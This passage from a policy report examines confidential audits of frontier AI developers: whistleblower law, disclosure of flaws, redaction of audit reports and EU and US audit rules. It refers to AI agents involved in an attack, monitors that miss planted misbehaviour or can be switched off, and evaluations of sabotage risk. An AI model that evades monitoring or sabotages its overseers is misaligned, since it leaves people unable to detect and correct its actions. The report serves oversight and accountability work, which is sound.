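| Labor Code section 1102.5 (California) | Employees who reasonably suspect that someone has broken the law | Government agencies, managers, authorised colleagues | No |
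| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Employees and contractors | Federal officials, Congress, managers, authorised colleagues | No |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (federal) | Anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to report a suspected crime or other violation of law | Government officials and lawyers | No |
| Whistleblower Directive (EU) | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work | The company's reporting channel, authorities and, in some circumstances, the public | Only if the company uses the auditor as its reporting channel |

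The EU directive offers a practical answer by letting a company appoint an outside party, including an auditor, to run its internal reporting channel. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to violations of the Act itself. American legislators could go further and add auditors to the list of recipients to whom disclosures are protected. Developers would reasonably object if this let employees give trade secrets to anyone who claimed to be an auditor, so the protection should apply only to auditors that already have a confidentiality agreement with the company.

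Until the law changes, an employee with a serious concern is safer taking it to a protected recipient before, or as well as, telling an auditor. The law then protects the report to that recipient, but the company might still punish the employee for talking to the auditor. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also allows employees to talk confidentially with a lawyer about a suspected violation. Auditors should therefore tell interviewees, before the interview starts, that they can get independent legal advice.

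Company policies give weaker protection than laws do. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes OpenAI's policy, published in October 2024 after a dispute over its restrictive non-disclosure agreements, as general, with few specific guarantees. Reports go through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Most staff work "at will", so OpenAI can dismiss them without giving a reason, and they could lose valuable future payouts. An auditor's employees have even less protection under SB 53 because they don't work for the developer, so they must rely mainly on the exceptions in their own contracts.

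### Warnings to other developers, governments and the public

An auditor's warning can do more good than an employee's because it can reach people who would otherwise not know they were at risk. It can also do more damage, because the auditor can't take back information about a flaw once a rival has it, and a false alarm from a respected auditor may lead several companies to spend weeks on a problem that doesn't exist.

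The auditor should first tell whoever can fix the problem or protect themselves from it, which may be another developer or a bystander. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its agents' activities and notified organisations whose systems the agents had affected, KJZZ reported. Those organisations needed to know what to check on their own systems, not how OpenAI had trained the agents. A public warning makes sense when users can act on it, for example by no longer asking a chatbot about drug doses. If only engineers can fix the fault, a public warning mostly helps attackers.

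Developers can sometimes warn each other without an auditor. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's public models in 2025, it was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in every model except o3. It wasn't acutely worried about large-scale sabotage by any of them, and was somewhat reassured that they had already been in use for some time. Waiting to publish therefore carried fairly little risk. If Anthropic had found a new route to a biological weapon, it would have needed to warn OpenAI faster and more privately.

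In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement under which its member companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, can share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The agreement lets a company warn its rivals without having to negotiate secrecy terms during an emergency. However, auditors are not parties to it, so an auditor has to persuade a member to send the warning. Developers outside the Forum, including the Chinese companies, may not receive it. The Forum hasn't published the full agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether a member ever has to share anything, or how quickly.

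Software companies have a longer tradition of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker, gives the maker time to fix it, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days, while the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University allows 45. The center also helps when a flaw affects several companies.

Disclosure deadlines work less well for AI models. A software maker can often fix a bug with a few lines of code, but an AI developer may have to retrain a model, and even then the behaviour may only become rarer. More importantly, a deadline works because the finder is free to publish when it expires. An auditor that needs the developer's permission to publish can't put the same pressure on the developer.

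Coordinated disclosure can also leave out people who need to know. In mid-2017, Google researchers told chip makers about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that affected most modern processors. The companies planned a joint announcement for January 2018, but the news leaked about a week early. Intel hadn't warned US government cybersecurity officials, so they learned of the flaws when the public did. An auditor that coordinates a warning between developers should decide at the start when to tell a government, because the developers may have little reason to suggest it.

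Auditors can contact a government testing institute about a concern if their contract allows it. SB 53 also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, and auditors could use it. Reporting this way doesn't release an auditor from a confidentiality agreement, so the agreement should name the agencies the auditor may contact.

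Everyone who receives a sensitive message also needs to know whether they may pass it on. The Traffic Light Protocol, maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, provides a set of standard labels:

| Label | Who may receive the message |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know |
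| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The difference between the two amber labels could cause trouble for an AI auditor because its clients may compete with each other. If Anthropic sent METR a warning marked TLP:AMBER, METR could read the label as permission to pass the warning to OpenAI. Anthropic would have to use TLP:AMBER+STRICT to prevent that. The labels prevent misunderstandings but not deliberate leaks. They have no legal force of their own, and a confidentiality agreement overrides them.

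### An invented case

An adviser works for developers A and B under separate confidentiality agreements. On 7 December, an engineer at A tells her that the company's monitor may stop reading an agent's log when the log gets very long. The monitor missed planted misbehaviour in 4 of 50 tests. A suspects a fault in an open-source library that splits logs into pieces, but it hasn't ruled out a mistake in its own settings. It expects to need two weeks to find out.

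The adviser knows from her work at B that B uses the same library. She can't tell B about A's tests, and she can't tell A that B uses the library, since that is B's secret.

She could wait for A to finish. But if the fault really occurs in 8% of runs, A has a 19% chance of seeing no failures in 20 more tests, so a few clean results wouldn't rule it out. A would need 36 clean tests to bring that chance below 5%. Meanwhile, some of the activity of B's agents could be going unmonitored.

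She shouldn't ask B, even casually, how it handles long logs. B would wonder why she was asking, and she would be using A's information for a purpose that A hadn't approved.

A could report the suspected fault to the library's maintainers. That would eventually reach every user, including small companies the adviser has never heard of, but a volunteer maintainer might take weeks to respond. If A and B both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, A could also send a warning through the Forum.

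The adviser should first ask A, that same day, for permission to warn other developers who might use the library. She should bring a short draft: "Check that your monitoring reads the whole of very long agent logs. An unconfirmed report suggests that a common log-splitting library may drop the end." The draft doesn't name A or give its test results. She should still tell A that a recipient who knows her client list might guess the source.

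She then writes a record of the concern, which only she and the senior reviewer at her own firm can open:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A's monitoring may miss the end of very long agent logs, possibly because of a fault in a shared library |
| Source | An engineer at A, who described 4 failures in 50 tests; the adviser has not seen the test records |
| Confidence | About 30% that the library is at fault |
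| Permitted recipients | The team at A and the adviser's senior reviewer; nobody else until A agrees in writing |
| Review date | Wednesday, 9 December, or earlier if A reports a new result |

The record doesn't mention B. If A later asked to see it, the adviser could show it without revealing anything about her other client.

A rough calculation shows why permission matters so much. Let *p* be the probability that the library is at fault, *H* the harm that an immediate warning would prevent if it is, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and *L* the cost of breaking A's confidence. Warning B now is better than waiting if

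*pH* > (1 − *p*)*F* + *L*.

Suppose *H* is 50, *F* is 5 and *L* is 20, all in the same units. At 30% confidence, the left side is 15 and the right side is 23.5, so the adviser shouldn't warn B without permission. If A agrees, *L* falls to zero and the right side to 3.5, so she should send the warning immediately. A's permission lowers the probability needed to justify a warning from 45% to 9%. Nobody can measure these values precisely, but the adviser can get permission in an afternoon, while A may need two weeks to be certain.

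Suppose A refuses permission, and on Wednesday its engineers reproduce the fault using the library alone. The adviser now puts her confidence at 80%. The left side of the calculation rises to 40 and the right side is 21, so on these numbers B ought to know, even if telling it breaks A's confidence. But the calculation doesn't override the adviser's contract, which is still in force. She should take the refusal to A's executives and then to its board, and ask them either to approve the warning or to send one themselves. If they also refuse, she should contact an agency that her agreement or the law allows her to tell.

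The adviser would be justified in moving up a step if the evidence were stronger, if the danger were greater or more immediate, or if A refused without giving a safety or security reason. If B were about to give its agents control of a power station, for instance, she shouldn't wait for Wednesday to call A's executives. Breaking the agreement outright would be defensible only if people were in serious and immediate danger and every permitted route had failed or was too slow. She should speak to a lawyer first if there is time, and she might still face a lawsuit.

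If A instead finds that its own settings caused the failures, the adviser should tell everyone who received the warning. Otherwise, B's engineers may spend the rest of December looking for a fault that does not exist.

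## Redacting and publishing the findings

Before an auditor publishes a report, the developer normally reads a draft and may ask for changes. Because most readers never see that draft, readers can't tell whether the changes removed a few lines about chip design or the main finding unless the auditor explains them.

### From draft to publication

The auditor should write down its conclusions before the developer comments on them, and keep a dated copy so it can later show what changed. The developer should respond with two separate lists. The first contains factual corrections, such as a wrong model version or a misread log. The auditor accepts those that are right and notes any remaining factual disagreements in the report. The second contains redaction requests, each with the exact words to remove, the reason for removing them, and replacement wording the developer would accept. The lists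 should stay separate because a request to "clarify" a sentence can remove as much information as a redaction, but readers can't see that anything was removed.

If the auditor thinks a redaction request goes too far, it should propose a smaller cut before starting a formal dispute under the contract. A developer that wants to delete a paragraph about a training method might accept replacing it with one sentence saying that the method exists and makes one of the safeguards less reliable.

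METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 took about a month. Anthropic sent METR a draft of the risk report, with its proposed redactions, on 11 February 2026. METR returned a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic had revised its report by 3 March. METR updated its review, submitted both versions to Anthropic for a publication check the next day, and published them on 12 March. An appendix quotes every issue that METR dropped after the revision, so readers can see what Anthropic changed and judge whether METR was right to drop each issue.

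The auditor then writes the redaction statement. At the top of their report on the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". METR's Frontier Risk Report has a nearly identical statement. This assurance is useful, but it covers only what mattered to the auditor's own conclusions. A reader with a different question, such as whether OpenAI's security staff reacted quickly enough, can't assume that nothing relevant is missing. The auditor could help by also giving the number of redactions and the subject of each.

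The auditor has to make sure its review still matches the published document. METR expected Anthropic to update the public risk report to resemble the 3 March version, and promised another review if changes in the final text materially affected its opinions.

It also matters who publishes the findings. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, OpenAI said it published excerpts from evaluators' reports in its system cards, the documents it issues with new models. It had the final say over what went in. An excerpt can be accurate and still leave out the evaluator's main worry. A link from the system card to the evaluator's own report would solve most of this problem.

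### Which removals are legitimate

Suppose an auditor has found problems with the way a company monitors its AI agents, and the company asks for five cuts:

| Passage in the draft | Company's reason | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|
| The exact command that disables the monitor | Security | Remove it, say that such a command exists, and restore it once the company has fixed the flaw |
| An agent's instructions for growing a dangerous virus | Dangerous detail | Remove the instructions permanently, but report that the agent gave them and how often |
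| The name of an engineer who dismissed an alert | Privacy | Replace the name with a job title |
| The formula the company uses to reward its agents in training | Trade secret | Remove the formula and describe in general terms what it rewards |
| "Staff dismissed 12 of 40 serious alerts without reading them" | Commercially sensitive | Keep it |

The last request is different because the sentence makes the company look bad but gives a competitor or an attacker almost nothing to use. A useful test is to imagine the same sentence with a good result. If staff had read all 40 alerts, the company would probably have been happy to see that published, so it objects to the finding rather than the kind of information. The formula passes this test because the company would want to keep it secret whatever the audit found.

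The test is harder to apply to a broad category. Anthropic said it redacted text from its Opus 4.6 report either because the text would directly increase the risk of misuse or because publishing it would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify doing so. The second ground requires weighing the company's interest against the public's, and Anthropic did that itself. It did let its technical employees and some outside reviewers read the text it removed, so they could have noticed an unjustified redaction.

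### When the trade secret is the evidence

Sometimes a company has a sound reason to hide the facts that readers need. This happened with METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. It also reported seeing no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers could see METR's conclusion but not the reasoning behind it.

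In its redaction statement, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. METR was also free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR could hardly describe some of the cuts without revealing what they contained. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal for questions this serious.

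Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot", he wrote, and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that an account of what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He added that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons and planned to publish its own analysis within weeks.

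This argument has merit because if rapid acceleration is dangerous, instructions for achieving it are dangerous too, and METR's finding strengthens the case for hiding the evidence behind it. But the redaction also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't know which reason counted for more. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, and readers need more than a range of 1.3 to 3 to check that. METR had also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's redactions then limited how precisely METR could correct that report.

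The auditor should insist on keeping the conclusion and its range of uncertainty, as METR did, and should say whether the hidden evidence is more or less worrying than the visible evidence. After that, the best remedy is probably for Anthropic to show the unredacted report to a government institute or another auditor, which would then say publicly whether it agreed with METR's reading. Anthropic could also promise to reconsider the redactions after a year, when its competitors may have discovered the same methods.

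### METR's comments on Anthropic's redactions

When METR first reviewed an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, it saw both the unredacted text and the version Anthropic planned to publish. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts. METR judged them on four criteria: what kind of information Anthropic had removed and how much, whether METR accepted the stated reasons, whether the cuts reasonably balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

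The cuts were fairly small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and how far its internal research had progressed. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed that there were no unmarked cuts. METR agreed that all the removed material was either risky or commercially sensitive, and thought that publishing it would have done little for transparency or safety, or even done some harm.

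METR did recommend that Anthropic summarize two details it had removed, which were how it ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. METR considered these the only redactions material to its assessment, since both affected how far it could trust the report's conclusions. The final version tells readers that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, along with some details about Opus 4.1. Readers still don't know the figure, but they know that METR saw it and which claim depends on it.

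In March 2026 there were five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason. Anthropic said four of them protected intellectual property, but METR thought one of these contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR said "public safety and operational security" would be more accurate. These corrections are small, but they make it harder for a company to hide information by giving an acceptable but inaccurate reason. METR also thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little harm. It said the redacted text had not greatly influenced its overall conclusions.

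METR's comments covered only text that Anthropic had written into the report and then removed. METR did not review whether Anthropic's private answers to its questions should also have been public. In October 2025, it also could not publish Anthropic's answers to its assurance checklist. A company could therefore easily pass a redaction review by leaving awkward facts out of the document from the start. To close this gap, the auditor could list the private answers that changed its opinion and say which ones it thinks the company should publish. METR already does part of this by marking the issues that private correspondence resolved.

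Anthropic also had power over METR's reviews. It checked the October review for confidential information and changed nothing. In March, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic also had a general right to veto the March review. METR disclosed this right and hoped to eliminate it from future agreements. METR's mostly favourable verdict on the redactions is believable, since the cuts were few and METR named the ones that mattered, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic couldn't have blocked it.

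METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026) still has a section on redaction decisions, although there were no specific redactions to assess. Including the section is more informative than leaving it out, because silence could also mean that METR was not allowed to discuss the subject.

### OpenAI's October summary

METR and Redwood Research accepted much less favourable terms when they tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to a Reuters story carried by CNA on 22 October 2026, they gave OpenAI a full 61-page internal report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The two evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, although they had been able to do so in some earlier evaluations. They said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

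A long private report makes sense for this kind of work, since OpenAI needed the technical details and they would also have been useful to attackers. The evaluators also said they never meant the pilot to make OpenAI's monitoring system fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*. It is much harder to see why they could not say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, since saying so would not have helped an attacker.

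Anthropic's veto formally gave it more control over METR's March review than OpenAI had over this summary. But METR could tell readers about the veto and about the one point it had reworded. In OpenAI's case, readers know that the company could make cuts but can't find out whether it did. The summary reported serious vulnerabilities, so OpenAI didn't remove everything unflattering, but it might have removed something worse.

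A commenter on the LessWrong version of Wijk and colleagues' August report argued that nobody should call it independent "in any sense" because OpenAI had the power to redact it. This goes too far, since Wijk and colleagues said what the redactions had affected and described the gaps in their data at length. The objection is stronger against the October summary, where the evaluators had to leave that information out.

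### What a credible report states

Readers who can't see the evidence can still judge how an auditor reached its conclusions if the report includes enough about the audit. The Canadian AI Safety Institute published *What information should AI evaluators share?* through Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), as part of a series by an international network of government testers. The table compares this guidance with what a confidential audit needs to disclose.

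| What the report should state | Details to include | Canadian guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which claims, models, versions and dates the audit covered | Yes, including the purpose of the evaluation, the intended use and the exact settings |
| Access | What the auditor saw, and what it requested but did not get | Not specifically |
| Time | When the work took place and how many days the auditor had | Not specifically |
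| Methods | How the auditor chose its tests, records and interviewees | Yes, in great detail |
| What it could not check | Claims it took on trust, and questions it had to drop | Partly: limitations and sources of error |
| Conflicts of interest | Payment, shares, past jobs and other ties | Yes: the evaluator's relationship with the developer |
| Who could edit | Anyone who could comment on, redact or veto the report | No |
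| What was removed | Number and subject of the cuts, who made them, and their effect on the conclusions | Only what the evaluator itself should withhold |

The gaps exist mainly because the Canadian guidance covers evaluations in general. Most of it would apply equally to a university laboratory testing a public chatbot, where no developer can edit the results. An auditor working under a confidentiality agreement needs the extra rows. AEF-1's checklist includes some of the same information, but a reader should not have to open a separate form to learn that the developer could veto the report.

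A disclosure about editing can be as short as one sentence. In a note on independence in its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. That disclosure changes how much weight a careful reader will give the rest of the post.

The guidance is stronger on statistics than most audit reports are. ISED recommends that almost every evaluation include a confidence interval, which shows how much a score might change with a different set of similar questions. For example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better. ISED also asks evaluators to explain to what extent people checked any grading done by an AI, which is sensible given the mistakes that AI readers made in the Hugging Face investigation.

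ISED accepts that evaluators must keep some things secret for their own reasons. They should not publish dangerous test questions or methods for getting past a model's safeguards, and they should hold back a large part of each test set to keep it out of models' training data. The report should therefore say who made each redaction, because readers otherwise can't tell whether an auditor was protecting its test or a developer was protecting its reputation.

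Under the guidance, the public gets enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as governments may get more sensitive material under suitable controls, and the developer may need everything, including the vulnerabilities. OpenAI's October exercise produced a version for the developer and one for the public, but the reported terms include none for trusted bodies. A government institute with the 61-page report could have confirmed that the public summary was fair.

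### What hidden removals cost the reader

A calculation shows how much a reader loses when a developer can secretly remove findings. Suppose that, before an audit, there is an 80% chance that a system is safe. The auditor reports a serious problem in 70% of unsafe systems and, by mistake, in 5% of safe ones. These figures are invented, but the pattern would be similar with others.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such systems, 800 are safe and 200 are unsafe. The auditor flags 140 of the unsafe systems and 40 of the safe ones. The other 820 get a clean report, and 760 of those are safe, so a clean report raises a reader's confidence in a system's safety from 80% to about 93%.

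If the developers remove half of the adverse findings without showing that anything was removed, another 90 reports look clean, and 70 of them are about unsafe systems.

| Adverse findings removed without trace | Safe systems with a clean report | Unsafe systems with a clean report | Chance that a system with a clean report is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 760 | 60 | 93% |
| Half | 780 | 130 | 86% |
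| All | 800 | 200 | 80% |

More generally, if developers remove a share *r* of the adverse findings, the chance that a system with a clean report is safe is

(0.76 + 0.04*r*) / (0.82 + 0.18*r*).

If developers remove every adverse finding, the public learns nothing from the audit, however good the auditor was. This also hurts honest developers, because readers can't distinguish their clean reports from edited ones. A reader who doesn't know about the removals will be 93% confident when they should be 80% confident.

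A redaction statement restores much of the lost information. Suppose developers remove all the adverse findings, and also remove something important from a fifth of the clean reports to protect real trade secrets. If auditors must say when something important has been removed, 344 of the 1,000 reports will carry a warning. Readers can again be 93% confident that the systems in the other 656 reports, all clean, are safe. Of the systems whose reports carry a warning, 192 (about 56%) are safe. That is well below the reader's initial 80% confidence, which gives developers a reason to redact as little as possible.

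The warning is still unfair to a company that only wanted to hide a training method. If the auditor may also state its overall conclusion, the 344 reports split into 164 clean ones and 180 adverse ones. Confidence returns to 93% for the clean reports and falls to 22% for the adverse ones. The conclusion is therefore the most important thing for an auditor to protect when negotiating redactions.

The calculation also assumes that readers know how good the auditor is. If the auditor catches only 40% of unsafe systems instead of 70%, a system with a clean report has about an 86% chance of being safe, the same as when half of a better auditor's adverse findings go unpublished. Readers can only estimate the auditor's skill from its methods, access and time, and from any evidence left unredacted. In METR's November assessment, readers saw the conclusion but little of the evidence, so their confidence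 depended heavily on what they already thought of METR.

If a developer blocks whole reports, the public may never learn that the 180 adverse reports existed. A published clean report still justifies 93% confidence, because nobody has disguised a bad report as clean. Announcing each audit when it starts would help. Readers who know about an audit will become suspicious if no report appears, and with these numbers they would be right to lower their confidence to 22%. In practice their confidence should fall less, because audits also run late or fail to finish for innocent reasons. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's March review, but it let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared.

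## What laws and established auditing professions require

As of December 2026, no law in force in the European Union or any American state requires a frontier developer to have an outsider audit its safety claims. Private contracts therefore set almost all of the confidentiality and publication terms that METR, Apollo Research and others work under. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, California has passed two laws about the auditors, and the EU can already examine models on its own authority.

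| Rule | Who chooses the auditor | Independence | Who receives the findings | What the public may not see | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, evaluation by the Commission | The Commission, which can use its own staff or appoint experts | Draft rules: the Commission takes account of ties in the past 12 months | The Commission | Trade secrets and other protected information | Developer: fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
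| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The developer, using published criteria | Evaluators must be independent and qualified | The developer and the EU's AI Office | Details that would raise risks or reveal secrets | No fine for breaking the Code itself, but the developer must show another way that it obeys the AI Act |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | The developer | Neither side has a financial interest in the other; the fee can't depend on the result | The developer, which sends a redacted copy to the state | Trade secrets; details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Developer: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
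| California SB 813 (voluntary) | The developer, if it wants an audit | No dependence on the developer; the fee can't depend on the result | Not specified for audits | Not specified for audits | Auditor: may lose its state designation |
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Not specified | No interest likely to impair judgement; no job talks during the audit | The developer | Not specified | Auditor: may lose its registration |

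### The European Union

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models), or to judge whether the developer complies with the act when the developer's documents aren't enough. This power took effect on 2 August 2026. The act mentions access through an API and "further appropriate technical means", including source code.

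In March 2026 the Commission published draft rules that go much further. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomes the draft for listing model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. Under the draft, the Commission could also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators were testing. OpenAI's November pilots do not offer employee-level access and, as far as the published terms show, do not offer that protection from logging either.

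Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the act to keep what they learn confidential. They must request only the data they strictly need, protect it, and delete it once they no longer need it. The article does not stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings. It covers experts the Commission appoints, but probably not an auditor a developer hires privately, so that auditor's duty of secrecy comes from its contract.

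The draft is weaker on independence. It lists ties such as shared ownership, staff and contracts over the previous 12 months, but the Commission only has to consider them, and experts do not have to declare their interests. Uuk notes that the European Medicines Agency considers industry employment over the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority considers a wider range of interests over the previous five. He also wants the rules to cover research funding and computing access, which would include the free credits that METR accepts.

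The draft also does not require anyone to publish what an evaluation found. The public could therefore learn less from a Commission evaluation than from a redacted METR report, even if the Commission sees more of a developer than any private auditor does. Uuk recommends requiring a redacted summary at the end of each evaluation.

The Code of Practice covers private evaluators. Developers can sign it as one way to comply with the EU AI Act, though Meta declined to in 2025. Signatories commit to having independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they search early and can't find qualified evaluators. In the second case, they must take the extra uncertainty into account but can still release the model.

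The Code has separate protections for outsiders who study a model after its release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers must give enough of these outsiders free access to the model's most advanced versions, including some with minimal safeguards, and can't train on the outsiders' tests without consent. Developers also promise not to retaliate against good-faith testing and publication, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. A general right to block reports would be hard to reconcile with this promise. But these protections don't cover pre-release testing, incident investigations or embedded assessments, the areas where developers have asked for the most control.

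The AI Office sees more than the public does, because signatories must send it their complete, unredacted safety frameworks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code confirms that Article 78 protects whatever they send.

### Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires these audits of companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

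The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act's section on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. This is narrower than checking whether a model is safe, and a company could pass by following an undemanding framework. However, the same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a thorough auditor could reasonably conclude that it must also test the company's main safety claims.

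The act gives auditors a legal right to all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes under the act. METR and Apollo have had to negotiate for this access. In return, the company may impose confidentiality, make the auditor read documents on site, and restrict notes and copies. The act's list of penalties does not mention denying access, so if a company made the audit impossible, the state attorney general would have to argue that it had failed to have an audit "as required".

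The act's independence rule would stop Anthropic from hiring Goodfire if Anthropic still owns part of it, but would not stop OpenAI, because the rule does not cover a competitor's stake. It is less clear whether Accenture's joint business with Anthropic counts as a "financial interest in the other party", a phrase the act does not define. The act sets no cooling-off period, but it does require the report to name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

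The act's biggest weakness is its limits on who sees the full report. The auditor gives the report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials ask to see the report, the developer may show them a version with the same kinds of redactions. Another clause exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the officials from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislature apparently expected them to obtain some, but the act does not specify how. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows, but the auditor has no right to challenge them or to say publicly whether they matter.

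Illinois could have copied a better redaction rule from the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms and search engines. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the audits required by the two laws. Under the EU law, platforms may also redact the audit reports they publish, but they must send regulators the complete report with their reasons for each removal. Trade secrets are a good reason to withhold a passage from the public, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from an attorney general who has a duty to protect it.

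Only the attorney general can sue, and the act sets no penalty for an auditor that does careless work. The fines are also small. A first violation costs at most $1 million, roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimate for a moderate-level audit, so skipping an audit could cost about as much as getting one. Under the EU's act, a developer with revenue of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million.

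### California and New York

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says both laws require developers to describe how they use third parties. A developer can describe this truthfully while keeping the third parties' findings secret by contract. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, so an employee who sees a misleading description has less protection there than in California.

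In September 2026 California added two laws about auditors. One of them, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Nobody has to hire one of these organizations, but each must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding or governance. The reports don't have to include what its audits found.

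SB 813 could still matter because cybersecurity lapses are among the grounds the agency must consider when suspending an auditor's designation. A designated auditor that had incidents like METR's in March and May 2026 might have to defend its security to the state as well as to its clients. Developers may also want a designated auditor because, if someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case.

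From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law to register. Its enacted text, published in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), has the most specific independence rules of the American laws. It bars auditors from evaluating their own work and from assigning people who held relevant jobs at the developer in the past 12 months. Nobody working on an audit may discuss a job with the developer while the audit is under way. The last rule would have barred the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic from working on the November assessment, if the law had been in force and had covered that kind of audit.

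AB 1405 probably wouldn't have covered METR's work, because METR was measuring how much AI speeds up research, not checking compliance with state law. Most of the model testing, incident investigation and embedded work of 2026 would also fall outside it.

Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the developer. The report must describe anything the auditor could not assess and any important gaps in its access, but the law does not require anyone to publish it. Earlier versions of the bill would have limited when auditors could disclose confidential information and made them wait 12 months before taking a job with a company they had audited. The legislature dropped both provisions, so confidentiality and later employment are left to contracts. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting instead of the law's.

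### Federal proposals and the White House Accord

The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal, so it imposes no duties on developers or auditors. Illinois law allows a state agency to let developers follow federal rules instead of the state's, but only if those rules require equivalent incident reporting and independent audits of how the developers assess catastrophic risk. A federal law that relied on company statements would not qualify. Congress could still try to override the state law.

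On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that breaks it may face public embarrassment and the president's displeasure, but an auditor could not use the accord to demand a document or to publish a finding that the auditor's contract forbids it to disclose.

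### Three older models

Financial auditing, bank supervision and nuclear inspection all give outsiders access to secrets. The details below are for the United States.

| | Auditor of a listed company | Bank examiner | Resident nuclear inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
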